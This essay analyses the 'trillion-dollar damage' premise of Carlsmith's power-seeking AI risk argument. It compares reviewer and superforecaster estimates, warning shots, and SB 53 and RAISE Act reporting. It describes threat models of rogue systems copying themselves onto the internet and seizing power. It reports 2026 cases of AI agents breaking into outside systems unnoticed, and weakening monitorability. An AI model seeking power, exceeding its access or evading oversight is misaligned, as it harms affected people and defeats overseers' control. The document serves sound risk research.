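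Most of this disagreement concerns the fifth premise. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's estimate for the fourth, and wrote that his own arguments don't necessarily make damage on the scale of climate change less likely. He gives the defeat of Nazi Germany as an example of the world responding effectively to a threat, but that war cost far more than a trillion dollars. His plan for dealing with a rogue system would also be expensive. Destroying 25 data centers worth $40 billion each would cost a trillion dollars, before counting any harm the system had done.

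One of Carlsmith's replies bears more directly on the fourth premise. He thinks Aschenbrenner assumes that people will correct every grab for power short of a takeover. But a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money there might become one of many problems that people tolerate. If enough systems did this, their damage could add up to a trillion dollars even though none came close to ruling anyone.

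### A narrow band of capability

In the same exchange, Carlsmith doubts that a warning shot would lead to a global moratorium. The system would have to be capable enough to frighten the whole world but not capable enough to succeed, which he says might be "a narrow band".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is very pessimistic about AI, puts much more weight on this idea in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. In his view, a small improvement in how well a system thinks can greatly increase what it can do. A million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might help with a task for which a million hours by six-year-olds would be useless. If AI systems improve that much over a weekend, they could go straight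 from harmless to unstoppable.

Carlsmith found a similar comparison between children and software engineers fairly convincing, but he noted that many technologies improve gradually. For example, the first powered aircraft flew only a few hundred feet. He also doubted that deployment would be a single irreversible step. He expected developers to try systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and take back some of the systems' influence if problems appear.

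Soares also thinks people would waste a trillion-dollar warning if they got one. He describes Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments won't even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, whereas huge businesses have a stake in AI. He expects people to explain away an AI disaster by saying the system "only made that mistake because it was too stupid".

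Carlsmith found the point about virus research fairly compelling, but countered with the reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters than the pandemic. He also imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humanity stops it by turning off the internet. He could easily see this leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought AI was unlikely to cause a disaster within so narrow a range.

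Carlsmith said he was considering changing his estimate for the fifth premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. A narrow band could change the fourth premise too. Carlsmith's original figures imply a 39% chance, given the first three premises, that damage passes a trillion dollars but people keep their power. If the narrow band cuts this to 5%, the other 34 percentage points must be assigned to other outcomes. The table shows two ways to do this.

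| | Damage stays under $1 trillion | Damage passes $1 trillion, but people keep power | People lose power | Fourth premise | Fifth premise, given the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original estimates | 35% | 39% | 26% | 65% | 40% |
| Narrow band, and more systems stay below it | 69% | 5% | 26% | 31% | 84% |
| Narrow band, and more systems pass through it | 35% | 5% | 60% | 65% | 92% |

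The fifth premise becomes much more likely in both cases. The fourth becomes less likely if the systems that would have fallen in the band turn out weaker, and doesn't change if they turn out stronger. Soares's view is closer to the last row. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has to estimate the two premises together, because lowering the fourth while keeping Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth would ignore that the argument also makes the fifth more likely.

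The argument works best for one system making one large attempt. Thousands of systems stealing money or computing time could together pass the threshold over many years, even if none of them could threaten humanity. For this kind of damage, the band is wide and includes systems only slightly better than people at fraud or hacking.

### How people responded in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 fit Carlsmith's description of warning shots fairly well. The systems were weak compared with the ones he worries about, the damage was small, and people responded within weeks.

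The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By October 1 it had resumed most of its testing. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company also asked for a stronger version of SB 53, the California AI safety law it had opposed.

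These reactions were much faster than the response to climate change, which supports Carlsmith's concession that people can trace harm from AI more easily. But they were also easy, because a testing institute can stop its tests for a few weeks without much harm to anyone. Thousands of companies that relied on a system to run their payments would find it much harder to turn off.

The institute's changes also apply to its tests and leave the models' objectives unchanged. That is reasonable for an organization that doesn't train the models, but Carlsmith warns that this kind of fix may not reach the underlying problem. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known security methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could secure its tests and still release a model with the same disregard for other people's systems. Anthropic went further and studied why its models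 had behaved as they did, and its next Mythos model behaved better in simulations, though not reliably.

California's government responded more slowly. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on November 16 that Bonta had sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack. This was nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, long enough for the length of task that AI models could complete to double at METR's estimated rate.

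The federal response leaves more to the companies. Duball reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers, but also that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. Such a framework may work for developers that want to be careful, but Carlsmith worries about those that don't.

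The public would probably support stricter rules. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll doesn't show how much the break-ins contributed to these opinions.

The year's events are stronger evidence against Soares's prediction of complete indifference than for Aschenbrenner's confidence. Developers and officials took small failures seriously. But OpenAI released another powerful model in November, and no one had to give up a widely used system.

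### What developers have to report

Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it, so California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

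New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

SB 53, as passed in 2025, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

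The law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, says leaving out such an attack was a mistake.

The $1 billion threshold applies to each incident separately, which leaves a larger gap for the fourth premise. A long series of $500 million thefts could total more than a trillion dollars, yet none of them would count as a critical safety incident based on cost. To catch slow damage, a law would have to require that much smaller incidents be reported and their losses added up.

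Developers also have to comply. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not publish them for its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) expects how California applies the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

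Even a prompt report would usually arrive too late to stop the attempt it describes. The longest of the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems lasted about 34 hours, less than half the time New York allows for reporting. Reports are more useful for preventing the next attempt, if somebody notices the first. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, and the company didn't find out until at least six months later. Such failures may become harder to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK institute, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

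## Why the invited reviewers' estimates differ

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Their estimates for the fourth premise range from 10% to 95%. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), published that December, collects the reviews and lists each reviewer's numbers and main objections in a table. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. All the estimates predate the break-ins of 2026, and all but Levinstein's were published before ChatGPT came out.

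| Reviewer | Background | Estimate for the fourth premise |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 95% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI forecaster | 90% |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster | 90% |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | Above 80% |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher | 80% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Later an alignment researcher at OpenAI | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 63% |
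| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 50% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher | 40% |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher | 30% |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 10% |

The median estimate is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's own. A twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, has no separate number in Carlsmith's table because he preferred a shorter version of the argument. But in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he briefly goes through all six premises and gives the fourth 95%. Including him raises the median to 72.5%. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in this format.

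The match between the median and Carlsmith's figure is weak evidence that he was right. The reviewers had read his probabilities in his report, and some started from them. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would "accept" the 65%. On the second premise, about incentives, four reviewers gave Carlsmith's 80%.

### What the questionnaire asked

The reviewers answered a common set of questions, except for Soares, who wrote free-form comments. The form had a summary of each part of the report, a question about whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and then questions about probabilities. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a loose sense of their views.

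A footnote explained one way to interpret a probability. Someone thinks a claim is less than 10% likely if they would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on 1 than when the claim is true. For the fourth premise, the bet must count only if the first three premises turn out to be true. Otherwise, nobody wins or loses. Wallace's 95% means he would risk up to $19 to win $1 on this bet. It doesn't measure how likely he thought it was that the first three premises are all true.

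He thought that was quite unlikely. The next table shows the reviewers' probabilities for the first three premises and the chance that all four are true. The last column shows what that chance would be if APS systems were certain to become feasible and the reviewer's other answers stayed the same. The table leaves out Anonymous 2, who gave no number for the third premise.

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible | Strong incentives | Safe ones much harder | First four premises all true | The same, if APS systems are certain |
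|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 73% | 86% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 39% | 61% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 25% | 34% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 14% | 22% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 14% | 21% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 9% | 16% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 5% | 21% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 3.6% | 4% |
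| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 2.3% | 23% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 1.8% | 6% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Wallace and Soares gave the fourth premise the same probability, but Soares's probability of a trillion-dollar failure of this kind by 2070 was about thirty times Wallace's. Almost all of the difference comes from the first and third premises. Even without Thorstad, the reviewers' estimates of the chance that all four premises are true vary by a factor of about forty, while their estimates for the fourth premise vary by a factor of less than ten. The reviewers disagreed most about whether the dangerous situation would arise.

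The last column also shows how much these numbers depend on forecasts from 2021. If a reader is now certain that APS systems are coming and accepts Wallace's other answers, the chance that all four premises are true rises from 2.3% to 23%, slightly above Carlsmith's. Anonymous 1's estimate hardly changes, because that reviewer already thought APS systems 90% likely.

This substitution is too simple for some reviewers, because their later answers depended on when APS systems would arrive. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that his long timeline was an important reason for his optimism about alignment. He expected people to have much more experience, and many capable but less dangerous AI tools, before truly dangerous systems appeared. If such systems arrive early, his figure for the third premise should probably go up, and his figure for correction might have to change too. Soares likewise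 told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if human-level general AI came after 2070.

### Doubts about motives mostly lower the third premise

Garfinkel, Thorstad and Levinstein all questioned the argument that misaligned systems would seek power. Garfinkel thought that restraint might be easy to train, Thorstad wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, and Levinstein pointed out that people aren't especially power-seeking. These doubts should mainly lower the third premise, since the fourth assumes that the tempting systems would seek power if somebody deployed them.

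Garfinkel gave the third premise 15% and the fourth 50%. He gave no explanation with the 50%, but his note on the third premise may help to interpret it. He was unsure how serious power-seeking had to be to count as misalignment, and assumed some minimum. This assumption excludes the most harmless systems, such as one that rents a single extra server, so the remaining systems should be more likely to do a trillion dollars of damage. A reviewer who counted every small grab for power would need a higher number for the third premise and a lower one for the fourth to express the same overall view.

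Thorstad's 30% is harder to interpret because he gave the third premise only a 0.1% chance of being true. To estimate the fourth, he had to imagine a world very different from the one he expected. Learning that he was wrong about the third premise might also change his mind about how well developers understand or test their systems. The summary of his review gives no reason for the 30%.

Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems would be closely connected with learning how their goals work, and he doubted that developers would teach goals with anything as crude as training data. If he was right, developers who could build an APS system would also know a lot about making it safe. The third premise describes a world where that connection has largely failed, so people can build very capable planners without being able to control the planners' goals. This may be why he put the probability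 of damage in that world at 95%, though the summary of his review gives no reason for the figure.

Anonymous 1 also thought that AI might need better control over its decision-making before it could become much more capable. But this reviewer gave the third premise 80% and the fourth 10%, almost the reverse of Wallace's estimates. Two people can apply the same reason for optimism to different premises, so comparing their answers to only one premise can make them seem to disagree more than they do.

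### Capability and how easily damage occurs

Aschenbrenner, who estimated 65%, gave the clearest reason based on capability. He wrote that damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible because a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI.

The comparison makes the trillion dollars easier to believe, but it doesn't cover the whole premise. Terrorists want to cause damage, while a misaligned system would cause it in the course of seeking power. An attack that shuts down a port for a month may be very useful to a terrorist group but useless to a system that wants more computing power. Aschenbrenner also expected most misaligned systems to be only subtly misaligned, which fits awkwardly with the argument. His example is a system that maximizes a country's economic output and neglects opera. Such a system might cause large losses as a side effect,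 but those losses count toward the premise only if they come from seeking power.

Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to advantages people might have apart from intelligence, and to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. Both are reasons to expect a capable system to fail. He still gave the fourth premise 80%, but he gave the fifth, which requires beating humanity permanently, 50%. The difference is reasonable because armies and aligned AI systems may be able to win a long conflict without preventing a trillion dollars of damage at the start.

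### Who would deploy such a system

The questionnaire may have led some reviewers to lower their estimates for the third premise because of doubts about deployment, which belong under the fourth. The reviewers read the summary of Carlsmith's deployment chapter just before the question about the third premise, and the summary of his correction chapter just before the question about the fourth.

Garfinkel wrote that the report's reasons why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part of it. He found the example of the intelligent chimpanzees especially helpful. Nanda thought that Carlsmith treated deployment too much as a matter of rational actors weighing pros and cons, and gave too little weight to biases. This matters most when the decision is close. Suppose a company would lose money on a release if the chance of disaster were above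 4%. The true chance is 6%, but managers who have spent three years on the product persuade themselves that it is 2%. They then release a system that a rational company would hold back if it knew the true figure.

Soares expected much worse. He imagines a developer that catches its AI system planning to kill everyone and retrains it until no such plans appear. Colleagues warn that the training may only have hidden the behavior, but the developer releases the system anyway. In another example, a government is already recklessly using a copy of an unsafe system, so the developer decides that releasing its own copy is the less dangerous choice. He thinks a system wouldn't have to look very safe to be released, because people who felt cornered would find ways to persuade themselves to release it.

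Carlsmith found the second example easy to imagine, but he thought that if the head of a leading AI company saw a plan to kill everyone, there would be a much bigger reaction than another round of training. He also expected long delays between developing a system and giving it wide influence. He doubted, for instance, that the military would put the first advanced AI it got in charge of nuclear weapons. He attributed those delays mostly to bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, and much less to a sense of responsibility about alignment. The delays could lower the chance of damage even if Soares was right about how people think.

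Lifland's main concern was how many people could decide to deploy a dangerous system. He thought the report encouraged readers to ask whether some particular set of systems would cause a disaster, when they should ask whether the world would reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Getting everyone to hold back is much harder than getting one company to do so, so very high probabilities of failure may be reasonable even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important and that the report could have emphasized it more.

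The number of developers could make a large difference to the estimate. Suppose each developer has an 11% chance of causing trillion-dollar damage by 2070, independently of the others. The chance that the premise is true is then 11% with one developer, about 30% with three, and about 90% with twenty. These figures are close to the estimates that Anonymous 1, Thorstad and Lifland gave, though nothing suggests that they reached them this way. Anonymous 1 did expect relatively few developers to be able to build APS systems, which is a reason to use a small number. If different developers' systems shared flaws, the risks would not be independent, and each additional developer would raise the total less.

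### Agreement on motives, disagreement on the total

Two people can agree about what misaligned systems want and still give very different estimates. The following numbers are an invented example. They divide the fourth premise into four parts, each conditional on the ones before it:

- Someone deploys a practically PS-misaligned system (90%).
- At least one such system makes a serious attempt to gain power (95%).
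- The attempt reaches enough money, machines or infrastructure to do a trillion dollars of damage (90%).
- People fail to correct it in time (85%).

The product is about 65%, Carlsmith's figure. Now suppose a second person accepts the first three numbers but thinks people are much better at correction, and so gives the last part only 13%. The product is then 10%, Anonymous 1's figure. Both people are 95% confident that deployed systems will make a serious attempt, so no argument about instrumental convergence would bring their estimates much closer.

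A third person could also reach 10% by accepting everything on the list except deployment, which they put at about 14%. The second and third people have the same total but should react differently to news. If a widely used model turned out to have been seeking power for months, the third person's main reason for optimism would be wrong, while the second person would want to know how quickly people dealt with it.

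Several small disagreements could also explain the gap between estimates. Taking ten percentage points off each of the four original numbers lowers the product to 41%, about the same as Tarsney's estimate. The summary of his review describes him as somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, which is consistent with either several small differences or one big one. Someone who thought each part was just 56% likely would arrive at 10% without being confident about any of them, but a total of 95% requires an average of almost 99% for each part.

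### How much to expect from warning shots

On the fourth premise, the reviewers disagreed most clearly about whether problems would be corrected in time. Anonymous 1 was optimistic that warning shots and feedback loops would prevent high-impact failures. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depended on such warnings, but that there were many ways suitable ones could fail to occur, and that civilization would probably respond inadequately.

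Warning shots were also one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting the premise, but he and Anonymous 1 disagreed about how much these events would help.

Nanda suggested treating warning shots as a separate variable. This would split the fourth premise as follows:

P(damage) = P(warning) × P(damage, given a warning) + P(no warning) × P(damage, given no warning)

The table gives three invented sets of numbers, with totals close to the estimates of Anonymous 1, Nanda and Kokotajlo.

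| Chance of a clear warning | Chance of damage after a warning | Chance of damage without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6% | 85% | 10% |
| 70% | 55% | 80% | 63% |
| 40% | 80% | 97% | 90% |

The split shows that a reviewer who relies on warnings to reach the lowest estimate, 10%, must be confident both that a warning will come and that people will respond well. If damage is 85% likely without a warning, the chance that none comes can be at most about 12%, even if people respond perfectly whenever one does. Someone who expects warnings but is unsure about the response would need another reason for optimism to get that low, such as expecting few systems to make serious attempts.

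The break-ins of 2026 support a high number in the first column, because developers noticed misaligned behavior while it was still doing little damage. They provide less evidence about the second column, since nobody had to give up a system that large parts of the economy depended on.

Anonymous 2 suggested that people might learn from human misuse of AI. A criminal gang that used AI to shut down several hospitals could frighten governments into restricting dangerous systems before any of those systems sought power. The gang's damage wouldn't count toward the trillion-dollar threshold, but the governments' response could help make the fourth premise false. Anonymous 2 nevertheless gave the premise a probability of more than 80%. The summary doesn't explain why this reviewer thought such warnings were so unlikely to keep the damage below the threshold.

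### The same optimism at different steps

Anonymous 1 and Anonymous 2 gave nearly opposite answers to the fourth and fifth premises. Anonymous 1 thought trillion-dollar damage unlikely, but gave a 90% chance that humanity would permanently lose power if it happened. Anonymous 2 thought the damage likely, but put the chance of permanent loss of power at far less than 1%. Combining each reviewer's two answers gives the chances of three outcomes if the first three premises are true.

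| Reviewer | Damage stays under $1 trillion | Damage passes $1 trillion, but people keep power | People lose power permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Aschenbrenner | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Carlsmith | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Anonymous 2 | Under 20% | Above 79% | Under 1% |
| Wallace | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Kokotajlo | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| Soares | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The middle column covers outcomes in which people survive a very damaging failure and learn from it. Anonymous 1 and Soares both gave this very little chance, though one was among the most optimistic reviewers and the other was the most pessimistic. Soares's low estimate follows from his view that few systems will be able to do that much damage without also being able to defeat humanity. Anonymous 1's numbers imply a similarly narrow range, but also that most attempts end before they reach it.

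Aschenbrenner gave the fourth premise 65% and Anonymous 1 gave it 10%, but their estimates of existential catastrophe, given the first three premises, are almost the same. Multiplying their answers to the last three premises gives 6.5% for Aschenbrenner and 6.3% for Anonymous 1. Aschenbrenner expected people to stop misaligned systems after a very expensive failure, while Anonymous 1 expected them to act before one. This difference may not matter much to someone interested only in extinction or permanent loss of control, but it matters a great deal to an insurer, a government or anyone living through the failure.

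A commenter in the discussion of *Reviews of is power seeking AI an existential risk* merged the last three premises into one, as Soares had, because separating them didn't help their intuitions. Merging removes the need to decide which premise should account for successful correction, but it also obscures the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 about when that correction would happen.

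### Second thoughts

Some people doubted their own estimates soon after giving them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the invited reviewers, wrote about the report in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021). He estimated the probabilities of the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He then decided that his probability for the fourth premise was too low and raised the total to about 4%.

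He didn't publish his figure for the fourth premise, but if he changed nothing else between his two totals, he must have raised it by about a third. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, his first figure was at most about 75%, or somewhat more if rounding exaggerated the change. Shah worked without Carlsmith's numbers, so the small gap between his total and Carlsmith's 5% is better evidence of real agreement than the reviewers' median is. Shah attributed the gap mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

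In the discussion of the reviews, Garfinkel also questioned his own estimate. He wrote that he was a little surprised that his answers implied only a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. His 50% for the fourth premise can explain only a small part of that gap, since raising it to 100% and keeping his other answers would only have doubled the total to 0.8%. He thought that dividing the argument into so many steps might have biased his answers downward.

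Kokotajlo's overall estimate was also higher than the product of his separate answers. He put the overall risk at 65%, while the product is about 44%, partly because he had similar worries about multiplying many steps. His answer on the fourth premise can account for very little of the gap, because it was already 90%, and raising it to 100% would have increased the product to only 48%.

Tarsney and Thorstad wrote their papers on instrumental convergence after these reviews. That work bears mostly on whether a system would seek power at all. If it changed their estimates, it probably changed those for the third premise, to which Thorstad had given 0.1% and Tarsney 50%.

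## Why superforecasters gave a lower estimate

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. After the first invited reviews came out, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had a group of them estimate the probability of the same six premises. They thought the first three were more likely than Carlsmith did, but they gave the fourth 25%, compared with his 65%.

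From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, called its most accurate forecasters superforecasters. Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed the tournament's evidence on accurate prediction in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Two years later, as an invited reviewer, he gave the fourth premise a probability of 90%. Most of the tournament's questions were about events a month to a year away, while Carlsmith's premises cover the period up to 2070.

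### How Good Judgment ran the exercise

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, supported the work with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters independently completed nearly the same questionnaire as the invited reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then moved the questions to a shared platform, where more superforecasters joined and participants could challenge each other and revise their answers. Forecasters could update their answers one last time in May 2023, and the headline figures are the medians of those final forecasts.

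| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
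| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Between the two rounds, the medians for the first three premises rose and those for the last three fell. Discussion may not have caused all of these changes, because the group had changed and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime.

The superforecasters also disagreed with each other. In September 2022 their estimates for the fourth premise ranged from 0.001% to 100%, wider than the invited reviewers' range of 10% to 95%. The AI experts among them tended to expect less damage, with a median of 13.5% compared with 40% for the rest.

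### How likely they thought the damage was

The superforecasters' 25% is conditional on the first three premises, which they thought much more likely than Carlsmith did. Taken alone, it therefore exaggerates how much less likely they thought a trillion-dollar failure was. Multiplying the medians up to a given premise gives the chance that it and all the earlier ones are true.

| All premises true up to | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
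|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

On these figures, Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on how likely the damage is. They differ much more on the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones and yet the damage stays under a trillion dollars. Carlsmith put this at about 7%, while the superforecasters' medians imply 31%. The other large gap is over whether the damage leads to disempowerment, for which Carlsmith's figure is ten times theirs.

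Keeping Carlsmith's first three estimates but replacing his 65% with the superforecasters' 25% gives a 5% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, half of what the superforecasters' own answers imply. Even the midpoint, 45%, gives 9.4%, which is lower than both Carlsmith's figure and the superforecasters'.

The near-agreement is partly an effect of multiplying medians, though. The median forecaster on one question may be a different person from the median forecaster on the next. Multiplying the September 2022 medians for the first four premises gives about 8.6%, but multiplying each forecaster's own four answers and then taking the median gives only about 2.7%. Only three of the twenty forecasters who answered all four questions had a product above Carlsmith's 13.5%, one of them at 81%. If the final forecasts had a similar pattern, a typical superforecaster still thought the damage was much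 less likely than Carlsmith did, although the gap was smaller for some of them than the 25% suggests.

The combined probability also depends on forecasts of whether APS systems would arrive at all. If a reader is now certain that they will, and keeps the other estimates, it is 13% using the superforecasters' medians and 21% using Carlsmith's estimates.

### What could explain the 25%

Doubts about whether AI systems would want power probably don't explain the lower estimate. Those doubts belong under the third premise, which the superforecasters thought more likely than Carlsmith did. They could still have expected the systems to want only a little power.

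People who read the third premise as including every small grab for power will tend to rate it higher and the fourth premise lower. One of the AI experts gave the third premise 100% and the fourth 0.001%. Two of the non-experts gave the third premise 5% and 10%, and both gave the fourth 60%. The group medians show the same pattern, with the AI experts at 65% for the third premise and 13.5% for the fourth, and the non-experts at 40% for both.

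But different readings can account for only part of the gap. Given the first two premises, the superforecasters' medians imply a 14.5% chance that the third and fourth are both true, while Carlsmith's figures imply 26%. If the superforecasters had lowered the third premise to Carlsmith's 40% and kept the same combined chance, their figure for the fourth would have been 36%, still far below his 65%.

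The superforecasters' expectations about capability may explain some of the remaining difference. Good Judgment also asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they gave a 40% chance that it would exist by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he questions whether that justifies such a large gap. Taken at face value, the answers imply that the superforecasters expected many APS systems to fall well short of AGI. Such systems might seek power without being able to do a trillion dollars of damage.

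The 2070 deadline could also have lowered their estimate. Suppose that once APS systems are in use, there is a 5% chance each year that their total damage passes a trillion dollars. The chance that this happens by 2070 is 79% if the systems arrive in 2040, but 23% if they arrive in 2065. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 12% chance by 2043, so many of them probably expected the most capable systems to arrive late. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying that by their 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, more than double their estimate for catastrophe by 2070. Some of their optimism therefore came from the deadline, and that part is less relevant to a reader who expects APS systems within a few years.

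The superforecasters' confidence in correction is clearest in the fifth premise, where they gave people a 95% chance of keeping power even after a trillion-dollar failure. Anyone that confident in people after a disaster would probably also expect them to prevent some disasters. But the superforecasters could instead have arrived at 25% because they expected developers to hold dangerous systems back.

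Superforecasters also tend to start from how often something has happened before. In another exercise, they gave a median probability of 0.35% that the world's energy use would double in a single year before 2045, and many cited the low base rate and the breakthroughs it would take. No computer failure has caused close to a trillion dollars in damage, so the same approach would produce a low estimate here. This approach works well when the future resembles the past, but the first premise gives reason to doubt that it will.

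### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a prediction into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after listing six stages Trump would have to get through. A 50% chance of passing each stage gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

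A forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* suggests that Silver probably judged Trump's chances in the later contests by what he already believed about the race, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Even people who know this rule tend to update too little. Thorstad faced an extreme version of this difficulty with the fourth premise, because he thought the third was almost certainly false.

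People who commit the fallacy are also reluctant to give numbers that sound overconfident. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this required something like an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Either number might have sounded rash by itself. A cautious forecaster who gives 90% to each of six steps that deserve 99% ends up with 53% instead of 94%.

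Good Judgment asked forecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different probability of catastrophe from the one they would have assigned directly, and in which direction. The invited reviewers had not answered this question. Most forecasters gave an overall estimate close to the product of their answers, but two AI experts did not. One expert's answers multiplied to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. The other had a product of about 0.007% and an overall estimate of 5%. The final medians differ in the same direction, with a product of 0.2% and an overall estimate of 1%.

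The fallacy may well have lowered the superforecasters' figures somewhere, but it is a weaker explanation for their estimate of the fourth premise. Their medians give a combined probability of 42% for the first three premises, so a typical forecaster did not have to imagine a very surprising world. Also, someone who privately thinks the damage almost certain might write down 75% to seem moderate, but would hardly go as low as the superforecasters' 25%.

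Carlsmith responds to the general worry by pointing out that an argument with few premises can also mislead, because it hides how many things have to be true for the conclusion to follow. His own estimates show little sign of the bias, since he gave the last steps a slightly lower probability in the short version of his argument than in the long one.

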